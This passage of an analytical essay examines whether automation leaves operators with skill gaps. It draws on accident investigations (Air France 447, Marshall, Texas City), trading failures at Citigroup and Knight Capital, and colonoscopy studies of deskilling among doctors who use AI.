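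The aircraft was still flyable. The left-hand display showed the wrong airspeed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand one for 61 seconds at most. In a simulation with no pilot input, the aircraft slowly rolled left but stayed close to its altitude. The copilots had to keep the wings level with small movements, hold a suitable nose angle and thrust, and find the checklist for unreliable airspeed.

Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked for a descent, but the pilot flying did not lower the nose enough. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot switched off, the stall warning began, and it sounded for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it, and the pilot flying continued to pull the nose up. When the captain came back, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet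 per minute. The captain did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off.

One crew's mistakes are weak evidence about pilots in general, so the BEA examined 13 other flights on which an A330 or the related A340 had lost reliable airspeed while cruising. The autopilot switched off on all 13, and the stall warning sounded on nine. None of the crews applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four did not correctly identify the problem. Even so, the crews stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, apart from some deliberate descents, and none lost control of the aircraft.

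If those flights were typical, crews normally did not use the procedure. None of the 13 crews used it, which puts the 95% upper bound on the share of crews who would have used it at about 21%. The wording may have discouraged some of them. The procedure began with steps to perform from memory, but only if the safety of the flight was affected, and Airbus told Air France in 2008 that safety was not affected in cruise.

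The long climb into a stall was unusual. The closest parallel is a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, on which both pilots also pulled the nose up when the autopilot switched off. But they pushed the nose down hard in response to the stall warnings, and the plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

### What the pilots had and hadn't learned

All three Air France pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous 15 months. But that exercise took place shortly after take-off, with no alarms and the stall protection still working. The copilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude. They had experienced stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the stall. At cruising altitude, the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller.

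The copilots therefore seem to have had a skill gap, but there is no sign that they had lost a skill. They resemble Ben, the recruit who joined the methanol plant after it was automated and never learned the manual job. Airliners cruise on autopilot, so pilots can't pick up this skill at work, and the BEA concluded that training did not make up for it.

The pilots may also have lost some skill. In the previous 30 days, one copilot had made one landing, the other two, and the captain three. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that long-haul pilots with about as few landings were less accurate when flying by hand. But landing is a different task from handling an aircraft at altitude, and there is no earlier test of how well these pilots once did that.

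The crew may have trusted the stall warning too little and the flight director too much. In the backup mode, turbulence can briefly set off the stall warning, and crews on earlier flights had tended to dismiss it as false. The BEA thought the Air France copilots may have done the same, especially if they shared a common belief that this type of aircraft could not stall. The flight director had disappeared from the displays and come back, which could make it look trustworthy again. Just before the long stall warning began, it was displaying a command to raise the nose slightly, and the BEA thought the pilot flying had probably tried to follow it. These are inferences, because neither copilot said aloud what they made of the warning or the flight director.

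Poor displays could also account for much of the confusion. The flight computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the crew got no message about it. The crew saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, in a quickly changing list of messages.

A worse flaw was that the stall warning went silent when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the system then treated its readings of the wings' angle to the air as invalid. The aircraft was still deep in a stall. When the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, the pilot then pulled the nose up and the warning stopped. Anyone who judged their actions by the warning would have concluded that pulling up was helping.

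The copilots lost track of the situation within about a minute of the autopilot switching off. The captain returned about half a minute later and did not work out what was happening either. This lack of awareness arose during the failure itself, but the copilots' missing training was an accumulated gap. It existed before the flight and persisted because the regular exercises did not cover what they had missed.

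### What Air France and Airbus knew

Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France crews reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed on the A330 and A340. Seven of the reports mentioned the stall warning, and two captains warned that the failure could be destabilising. After the accident, the airline searched its flight data and found six more cases that crews had not reported as safety incidents.

Air France's flight safety staff interviewed most of the pilots who had filed reports, and the airline circulated a note about the incidents. In autumn 2008, it concluded that the incidents did not immediately affect safety. Its engineers pressed Airbus for a solution to the icing, and in April 2009 the airline decided to replace the pitot tubes on its whole long-haul fleet. The first batch of new tubes arrived six days before the crash.

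The airline was repairing the instrument but had not closed the gap in training. According to the BEA, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities all considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path. They did not notice that crews weren't using the procedure.

In 2006, an internal Air France commission reviewed the airline's incidents and accidents since 1985. It found weak piloting skills among some long-haul pilots and some who had come straight from flying school, and weaknesses in how crews understood their situation when systems failed. Air France then reorganised its training, but the 2008–2009 programme still had crews practise handling unreliable airspeed readings only for the period after take-off.

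Better training would probably have improved the odds of saving the aircraft, since at first the pilots only needed to make small movements of the controls. But the copilots also had to cope with surprise and misleading displays. In Casner and colleagues' test with false airspeed readings, pilots who regularly practised with puzzling readings did no better than the others. Training in which pilots know a failure is coming may not prepare them well for an unexpected one.

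The French courts have disagreed about who was responsible. In 2023, a court found that Air France and Airbus had made mistakes but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash. In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions, and called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen". Air France was accused of not training crews for iced pitot tubes, and Airbus of doing too little to warn airlines and ensure such training, AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports. Both companies said they would appeal.

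The ruling supports the view that someone could have known of the danger. It also held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", which goes further than the BEA did. The BEA does not assign blame, but its account of the sequence that led to the accident includes the crew's control movements and their failure to recognise the stall.

### The pipeline at Marshall

On the evening of 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline burst in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. Its owner, the Canadian company Enbridge, was finishing a planned shutdown of the line from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. According to the NTSB's *Marshall, Michigan* (2012), more than 17 hours passed before anyone discovered the rupture.

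Operators received a series of alarms but attributed them to column separation, a gap in the liquid inside the pipe. They believed they could close the gap by pumping harder (Michigan Public, 2012). They restarted the line twice, pumping for an hour the first time and at least 45 minutes the second. They learned of the rupture at 11:17 the next morning, when someone called the control room's emergency line, according to Canada's National Energy Board.

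The operators saw the low pressure but misunderstood what it meant. They attributed it to a gap in the liquid, which was reasonable at first, because pressure falls during a shutdown and either a gap or a hole in the pipe can keep it low. The restarts should have helped them tell the two apart, because pumping fills a gap and lets the pressure recover, while a burst pipe keeps losing oil. The longer they pumped without restoring normal pressure, the less likely their explanation became.

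About 843,000 gallons of oil escaped, and Enbridge pumped 81% of it into the line during the two restarts. The operators' mistake made the spill about five times as large, but it did not cause the rupture. Earlier inspections had reported corrosion and crack-like defects on the section that failed, and Enbridge had not examined any of them in the field, according to the US pipeline regulator, PHMSA (2012).

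Enbridge's rules required operators to shut a line down if they could not explain its condition within ten minutes, but control room staff had come to accept exceeding that limit. NTSB chair Deborah Hersman said staff had failed to follow the company's shutdown procedures "through three shifts". According to the *NTSB* report in the Oil & Gas Journal, the board saw the dismissed alarms as evidence of inadequate training.

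The fact that three shifts made the same mistake does not prove that the whole control room lacked the same knowledge, because the shifts were not independent. The first could have passed its diagnosis on to the next, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* passed on a wrong position at the change of watch. The accepted habit of exceeding the limit is better evidence that a gap had built up, because it existed before that night and a manager could have found it by comparing past alarms with operators' responses.

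Enbridge's management seems to have viewed its control room very differently. Ten days before the rupture, a vice president testified that the control centre's response "can be almost instantaneous", according to The Tyee (2012).

The case shows that remote operators may depend entirely on their interpretation of a few readings, since nobody in Edmonton could see or smell the oil. It doesn't show that automation had made the operators worse at their jobs. Large ruptures are rare, so operators would have little experience of them however a company ran its pipelines.

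### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. Operators were restarting a unit when a distillation tower flooded with liquid hydrocarbons, and the pressure forced a geyser of liquid out of a vent stack. Many of the victims were in or near work trailers close to the stack, according to *Accident*, the US Chemical Safety Board's page on the case.

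The operators had pumped liquid into the tower for about three hours without draining any. The level indicator misled them by showing the level falling as the tower filled, and a high-level alarm did not sound. In its preliminary findings, the CSB (2005) concluded that, because of existing malfunctions, the tower should not have been started.

The operators clearly did not know the level in the tower, but much of that was due to faulty instruments. Repairs had been left to build up, and in such a case the operators themselves need not have developed any gap over time.

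There is some evidence of a skill gap too. The refinery had cut its training staff from 28 to eight, and operators had no simulator to practise startups on. An operator who had practised might have been suspicious when the tower's indicated level fell even though it had taken in liquid for hours and released none. But the operators had also worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more consecutive days, and exhaustion could have caused the same failure even in very well-trained people.

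Investigators disagreed about how much to emphasise the operators. BP's own team listed the startup procedures and the "application of knowledge and skills" among four critical factors, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006). The CSB, which interviewed 370 witnesses, attributed the disaster to organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of BP. The Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* describes one of these deficiencies, which was that cost had discouraged managers from replacing the old vent system with a flare, which burns off escaping gas. It also reports that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. The operators' mistakes might therefore have killed nobody if BP had installed one.

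Texas City is therefore weak evidence about automation. Operators still do most of the work of starting up a unit themselves, and they do it badly if they seldom do it and have no chance to practise. Automation makes this problem more common, but it did not cause it at Texas City.

### How the cases fare against the four tests

The tests for an accumulated gap give a different result in each case.

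| Test | Air France 447 | Marshall | Texas City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the gap exist before the failure? | Yes, the copilots had never practised hand-flying at high altitude | Probably, since staff already accepted exceeding the ten-minute limit | Probably, since operators could not practise startups |
| Did it grow or persist because nobody repaired it? | Yes, regular training did not cover it | Probably | Probably, as the refinery had cut its training staff |
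| Could someone have known of it? | Yes, from incident reports and the 2006 review | Yes, from earlier alarms and the responses to them | Yes, from the lack of training |
| Did it contribute to the outcome? | Probably, together with misleading displays | Yes to the size of the spill, no to the rupture | Unclear, because of false readings and exhaustion |

In all three cases, the clearest evidence is of things operators had never learned or practised, or rules they had stopped following. No series of tests shows operators doing the task well and then getting worse, so the accidents add little to the research on skill decay. They do show that a lack of practice can go uncorrected in large companies with safety departments, formal procedures and regulators.

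### Hindsight and selected cases

Anyone who knows how an accident ended can easily pick out the warnings that mattered. In a 1947 example from *Perspectives on Human Error*, investigations of American military crashes blamed the pilots because the aircraft were flyable and other pilots had flown them successfully. Paul Fitts and Richard Jones then studied how pilots used their cockpits and found that the instruments and controls systematically led people into mistakes. As *Perspectives on Human Error* points out, the earlier investigators had assumed that the person closest to the failure was its cause.

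Blaming the organisation is just as prone to hindsight bias. Air France's decision in autumn 2008 looks terrible now, but by the end of that October the airline had seven reports of unreliable airspeed, and all seven flights had ended safely.

We can judge that decision using only what the airline could have known. With seven safe outcomes, the 95% upper bound on the chance of losing the aircraft in such an event is about 35%. Airbus knew of 17 cases at several airlines by December, which lowers the bound to about 16%. The true risk was probably far smaller, and the recorded flight data gave some reassurance about how far each aircraft had strayed. But so few cases could not show that the next event would be safe. The crews' actions gave Air France better grounds for concern than the flights' outcomes did. Even without foreseeing a crash, the airline could have noticed that pilots weren't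 using the procedure.

The BEA's comparison with other flights also helps guard against hindsight bias. Its human factors group asked whether another crew would have responded the same way. The answer was largely yes for the unused procedure and the first brief stall warnings, but the other flights suggest that another crew would not have made the sustained climb.

Investigators also seldom study uneventful days, which makes it hard to tell whether a factor common in accidents makes them more likely. Suppose that 70% of crews in stall accidents have never trained for a stall at high altitude. If 70% of all crews lack that training, the figure doesn't show that lacking it makes an accident more likely. The Air France 447 crew had the airline's standard training. That training can't explain why this crew lost control and others didn't, though it may explain why every crew was more vulnerable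 than it needed to be.

To find out, researchers would have to give only some crews the additional training, then surprise all of them with the same failure in a simulator. Accident reports can suggest which failures to include, but they can't replace such an experiment.

Automation can prevent many accidents and still cause a few. This answers the most sweeping objection, which is that automation can't make operators so much worse because airlines have far fewer fatal accidents per flight than before it spread. Suppose there are ten fatal accidents for every ten million flights without automation, and that automation prevents nine of them but adds one because pilots lack practice. That leaves two accidents, so flying is five times as safe as before, but the gap in skill causes one of the two.

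Those numbers are invented, and nobody can work out the real ones from accident statistics, because engines, weather radar, air traffic control and training improved over the same decades. The falling accident rate is a strong argument against getting rid of automation, but we can't tell from it whether pilots get enough practice.

### Do "complacency" and "loss of awareness" explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" relabel errors without explaining them. For example, an investigator might say that the Marshall operators restarted a burst pipeline because they had lost awareness of its condition, and then cite the restart as evidence that they had lost awareness. Such an explanation can't be proved wrong, and it doesn't show what to change.

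The labels can also do harm outside research. Investigators and courts have accused operators of "losing situation awareness" as though it were negligence, when they may have established only that the operators did not know something that became obvious afterwards.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. Researchers can measure each through behaviour, physiological signals or people's own reports, and can distinguish it from performance. A claim about awareness can therefore turn out to be false, because researchers can find that awareness was good when performance was bad.

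The 2008 reply works well for experiments. In Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear simulator study, for instance, awareness and fault handling were scored separately, and the scores moved in the opposite direction to the one the trade-off theory predicts. Awareness is therefore more than a new name for an error, because measuring it can produce results that contradict a theory. The reply did not defend complacency in the same way, and that term is harder to defend because, as Moray objected, a missed failure alone doesn't prove complacency.

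Dekker and Hollnagel's charge is much harder to answer for accidents, because nobody was measuring awareness or trust at the time. Investigators have to find evidence that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as the cockpit recording from Air France 447. About a minute after the stall warning began, the pilot flying spoke of an impression that they "have speed", then reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. These words and actions suggest the pilot feared they were flying too fast. That is more informative than saying the crew had lost awareness, and it points to specific remedies, such as a display of the wings' angle to the air and training in what the shaking before a stall feels like.

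The same standard applies to the gaps described here. A skill gap helps explain why the copilots stalled the aircraft only because records from before the flight show which exercise their training lacked, and because the task required it. If the stall were the only evidence of a gap, "skill gap" would be another label for the stall and wouldn't explain it.

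## What do trading failures show?

Trading systems record orders and alerts to the second, so regulators can reconstruct a trading failure in about as much detail as investigators can reconstruct an air crash. Two well-documented cases are a mistaken order at Citigroup in London in 2022 and a software failure at Knight Capital, a US broker, in 2012. People made mistakes in both cases, but the regulators found far more evidence about the firms' controls than about whether anyone had lost skill or trusted a system too much.

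### A $58 million order that became $444 billion

Two UK regulators fined Citigroup's London trading firm over the error. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and major investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give nearly the same account of the morning.

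On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order system had one box for the dollar value of a basket of shares and another for the number of units of an index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth almost $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

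The trader checked the size. The field they looked at normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the system used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader but only repeated the number they had typed. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56, a window opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible at a time. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks, which traders can't override, and the rest were soft blocks, which they can. Reading the whole list at two seconds per warning would have taken about 24 minutes. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through it. One soft block, at the bottom of the list, concerned the size of the whole basket, but its message was only that the system couldn't find the value because market data was missing.

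A second window asked for final confirmation and displayed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked OK.

Automatic controls stopped much of the basket along the way:

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected some orders on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
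| The trading system suspended others after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading algorithm also limited the damage, because it scheduled the sales in small slices over the whole day. It had sold $1.4 billion of shares by 09:10:30, when the trader cancelled the order. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

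None of the staff who monitored trading had warned the trader. The trading system had raised 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each incoming order, because every order exceeded $25 million. The staff who normally watched for such alerts were on leave. Their replacements usually monitored orders from outside clients and were busy with those clients' questions about the falling market. They phoned Citigroup's trading desks and read the newswires to find the cause of the fall, while their own monitoring system linked all 284 alerts to a single trader.

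A second team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake without help. At 09:07, they opened a risk display, expecting a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. They saw one of $800 million that would gain if shares fell, and it was growing quickly.

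### Limits that were too loose or missing

The hard block stopped any single stock order above $2 billion. Orders in the mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion, so most passed. Three days after the error, Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million. That limit would have let through at most $73 billion of the $196 billion (291 orders × $250 million).

A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and its London desk added one 11 days after the error.

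Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by 15%. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. The higher threshold may well have been sensible in 2020, but someone still had to notice when the reason for it had passed.

### Four years of warnings

The PRA traced Citigroup's problems to 2018. That May, a client wanted to move a large shareholding from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff on the desk that provided cover in 2022 split up the buy order and resubmitted part of it, but didn't see the alert about the rejected sell order until after the closing auction. Citigroup had bought 2 million shares without selling any, and lost $2.7 million.

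The monitoring system had not ranked alerts by size, so staff worked through them in sequence. Citigroup recognised that it needed to rank them. It also made the trading system check orders against exchanges' size limits.

In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks. They warned that erroneous orders could get through and disrupt the market. Ten days later, the PRA wrote to trading firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades.

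That November, a trader on the desk involved in the 2022 error closed a pop-up about price limits and sent the orders anyway. The trader explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. This time the warning mattered, because a software update had applied clients' price limits to Citigroup's own trades and nobody had told the desk. The loss was minor, and Citigroup corrected the software.

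Another software change, in January 2021, accidentally switched off a control against duplicate orders. Four months later, Citigroup's system sent an exchange about 600 orders a second, more than a million in all, before staff stopped it. The exchange spotted the problem before Citigroup's monitoring staff, who had received no alert because the alerts depended on the control that was off.

Audit results were getting worse too. Auditors rated 79% of the desk's controls effective in June 2018 and 61% in November 2020, although they tested more controls the second time. In September 2021, two audits of electronic trading found that it needed "considerable improvements". The PRA also told Citigroup that its controls fell short in 2019, 2020 and 2021.

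Citigroup fixed a large majority of the issues its auditors and compliance staff had raised, and kept the PRA informed. An audit in November 2020 found that front-office staff were effectively monitoring alerts about breached limits. But Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never tested how a mistaken order would pass through all of them. The weaknesses in its controls accumulated, and managers almost certainly knew about them.

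### What the regulators did not measure

The regulators found that key limits were missing or too loose, that traders could easily click through warnings, and that monitoring failed. They did not measure the trader's skill or trust. Their notices give no figures for how often traders overrode warnings or how often those warnings were false.

Traders may have learned from false alarms to ignore the pop-ups. The trader's explanation in November 2020 fits this, but it concerns one kind of warning and probably a different trader. But a $58 million basket spread over 349 stocks averages about $166,000 per stock, far below the $50 million at which a soft block appeared. The order the trader meant to place should therefore have produced few warnings about size, if any, so a list of 711 should have looked strange unless long lists were common whenever market data was missing. A record of past warnings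 and overrides could settle this, but the auditors had found that nobody was monitoring the overrides.

The trader's mistake at the final confirmation is harder to blame on poor design, since the confirmation displayed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. But the trader had already checked the size once and seen the expected number. The trader may have clicked OK out of habit, inattention or misplaced trust in the earlier check, and it's impossible to tell which from the outcome alone.

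The evidence is stronger that the covering desk had a gap beforehand. Its staff did not ordinarily monitor suspended orders from Citigroup's own traders, and the arrangement for cover was based on a "general understanding". A drill could have shown whether they knew what to do. But the regulators did not establish whether the staff misunderstood the alerts or were too busy to read them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

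Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software flooded the market with unintended orders. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traces the fault back nine years.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on again.

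In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. The new code should have replaced the old code on all eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending staff emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

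When the market opened, Power Peg started up on the eighth server. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not display the limit, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large ones came from.

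Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology staff searched for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused orders to activate Power Peg on those servers too. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million. It later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

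This was mainly a failure of deployment and control. A second technician could have found the missed server, and an automatic limit on Knight's total exposure could have stopped the router however the staff reacted. Calling the staff complacent about the emails would also be unfair, since Knight had not assigned anyone to read them.

The staff's response still affected the size of the loss. If losses had built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have reduced them from $460 million to about $51 million. The staff could see that something was wrong but not what it was. Removing the latest change is often a sensible response to a fault that appears just after an update, but it works only if the previous version was safe. After nine years, the staff may not have known what Power Peg did. The SEC did not report whether anyone there had once known, so the case is not evidence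 that knowledge had faded.

Knight had its own warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote prices in the real market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected the system involved but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

The tests for an accumulated gap give clearer results for the people monitoring and repairing the systems than for Citigroup's trader:

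| Test | Citigroup's trader | Citigroup's covering desk | Knight's technology staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the gap exist before the failure? | Unknown | Probably, since staff didn't normally monitor these orders | Probably, since they had no incident procedure to learn or practise |
| Did it grow or persist because nobody repaired it? | Unknown | Probably | Probably |
| Could someone have known of it? | Perhaps, from a record of overrides | Yes, from a drill | Yes, from a drill |
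| Did it contribute to the outcome? | Unclear | Probably, by delaying the cancellation | Yes to the size of the loss, no to the original fault |

### Why speed changes the skills that matter

Nobody can take over by hand from a router that makes an average of about 1,500 trades a second, as Knight's did. The pipeline operators at Marshall had hours to correct their mistake, and the pilots of Air France 447, who had only minutes, could still fly the aircraft by hand. Forgetting how to trade manually may therefore not be a relevant skill gap. The skills that matter more are setting limits in advance, recognising serious alerts and stopping the system.

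Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the order and succeeded about three and a half minutes after opening the risk display. That delay was roughly a quarter of the time the order was trading. The regulators did not explain why the earlier attempts failed, so the cause may have been the software or a lack of practice.

Stopping halfway can also leave a firm exposed. Citigroup lost money in 2018 because part of the purchase went through but none of the sale did. Switching off Knight's router would not have got rid of the shares Knight had already bought. Staff have little time to weigh this risk during a failure, so a firm has to decide beforehand when to disconnect a system and who may do it.

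Much of the operator's work therefore takes place before anything goes wrong. An operator who sets a limit too high may not find out for years, because a loose limit causes no trouble on ordinary days. A limit set too low blocks legitimate orders or produces warnings that traders learn to dismiss. Hard blocks at least don't depend on anyone paying attention at the time, which is a good reason to use them for errors as large as Citigroup's.

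### What the rules ask of supervisors

Regulators require firms to maintain these skills. Under the EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), firms that use trading algorithms must employ enough people with the skills to manage them. They must define these skills, keep them up to date through continuous training and evaluate them regularly. Risk and compliance staff must be able to follow up automatic alerts and have the authority to challenge traders. Compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. They must also be able to reach whoever can operate the "kill" function, which withdraws the firm's outstanding orders. After leaving the EU, the UK kept the requirements on staff skills in *General Organisational Requirements*.

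The regulation also requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor algorithms in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds, and staff must respond "in a timely manner". Firms have to test periodically whether the right people can reach each other in an emergency.

Citigroup's case shows that a firm can have the required monitoring team without getting the intended protection. According to the FCA, Citigroup set up its second monitoring team in 2018 in response to the requirement for independent monitoring. In 2022, the team's software filtered out nearly all the relevant alerts. The trading system's own alerts appeared within seconds, so faster ones would have helped little.

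The articles on staffing and monitoring don't set a pass mark or a minimum amount of practice at stopping a system. A firm could meet the training requirement and still not know how its staff would handle 284 alerts on a bank holiday.

### What regulators have found since

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and the firms' self-assessments had generally improved since a similar review in 2018.

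Compliance staff at some firms had very strong technical knowledge and challenged the people who built the algorithms. At other firms, they knew too little to do this well, and some had a weak understanding of the firm's trading controls. Some firms left compliance training out of their self-assessments. Some that bought algorithms from outside suppliers lacked a good technical understanding of how those algorithms had been developed.

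The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used attestations with two firms to make sure they made progress. Its review relied on firms' documents, a data request and meetings. It did not test how well staff responded to a failure or track their knowledge over time. The findings therefore support concern about gaps in knowledge but don't show that automation caused the gaps or that they were growing.

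In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a non-binding briefing on algorithmic trading for national supervisors. According to *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, by the law firm Linklaters, the briefing repeats that compliance staff need a general understanding of the systems and adds that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

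In October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI across financial services. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the good examples included trained oversight staff and human oversight that is more than box-ticking. The FCA proposed no new rules, so firms still have to work out for themselves how to tell whether their staff can provide such oversight.

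## Do people who work with AI develop the same gaps?

Most of the automation described so far follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and they now do work that earlier automation barely touched, such as reading medical images and writing software. Research on how they affect the people who work with them is only a few years old. The best field evidence comes from colonoscopy, because doctors already measure how well they perform the procedure.

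### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI software can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

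The software seems to help while it is on. A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals found that adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted the software and fell slightly at the others, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors who use AI perform colonoscopies without it. The study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. After introducing AI, the centres used it on randomly chosen days.

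In the three months before the doctors started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

It is much less clear that AI caused the drop. Although the days were random, the timing of the AI's arrival was not, and other things changed at the same time. The share of men among the patients rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised detection, since men have more adenomas. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before the AI arrived.

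The researchers could not adjust for factors they had not recorded. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The real increase was probably larger, because the second figure excludes each centre's first 100 examinations with the new system.

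Oddly, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients on the days with AI, according to Scimex's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*. That is a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier, although the difference is small enough to be chance. Perhaps the doctors had got so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it. But a heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also have lowered detection on days with and without AI.

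### A longer study that found no loss

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single Japanese hospital for three years. The hospital had installed AI in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. There were 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

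Doctors did not become worse at detecting adenomas without AI. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced got better at finding them without it, and the others stayed about the same.

Several differences between the studies could explain why they disagree. Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* that about two thirds of the patients in Japan came for screening or because of a stool test. In Poland, only 2% came because of a positive stool test, and many had symptoms such as a change in bowel habits.

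Case mix matters because a patient counts towards the detection rate once the doctor finds a single adenoma. Suppose a doctor's chance of spotting any given adenoma falls from 70% to 60%. The detection rate then falls by ten percentage points among patients with one adenoma each, but only from 97% to 94% among patients with three. A hospital whose patients tend to have several adenomas could therefore miss a real decline.

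The Japanese study also has no group of doctors who never used AI. Doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, and this could hide a loss of skill. The researchers acknowledge in *Reply to Henry and East* that their doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, which makes the effects of each hard to separate. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* adds that the researchers included developers of the AI system.

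The length of exposure makes the disagreement more puzzling. If skill fades through disuse, three years of AI should reduce it more than three months. The Polish doctors also kept working without AI on about half of their cases, and Tatel's meta-analysis suggests that even people who stop practising altogether take about six months to lose half of what they gained in training. A loss of skill therefore poorly explains such a quick fall.

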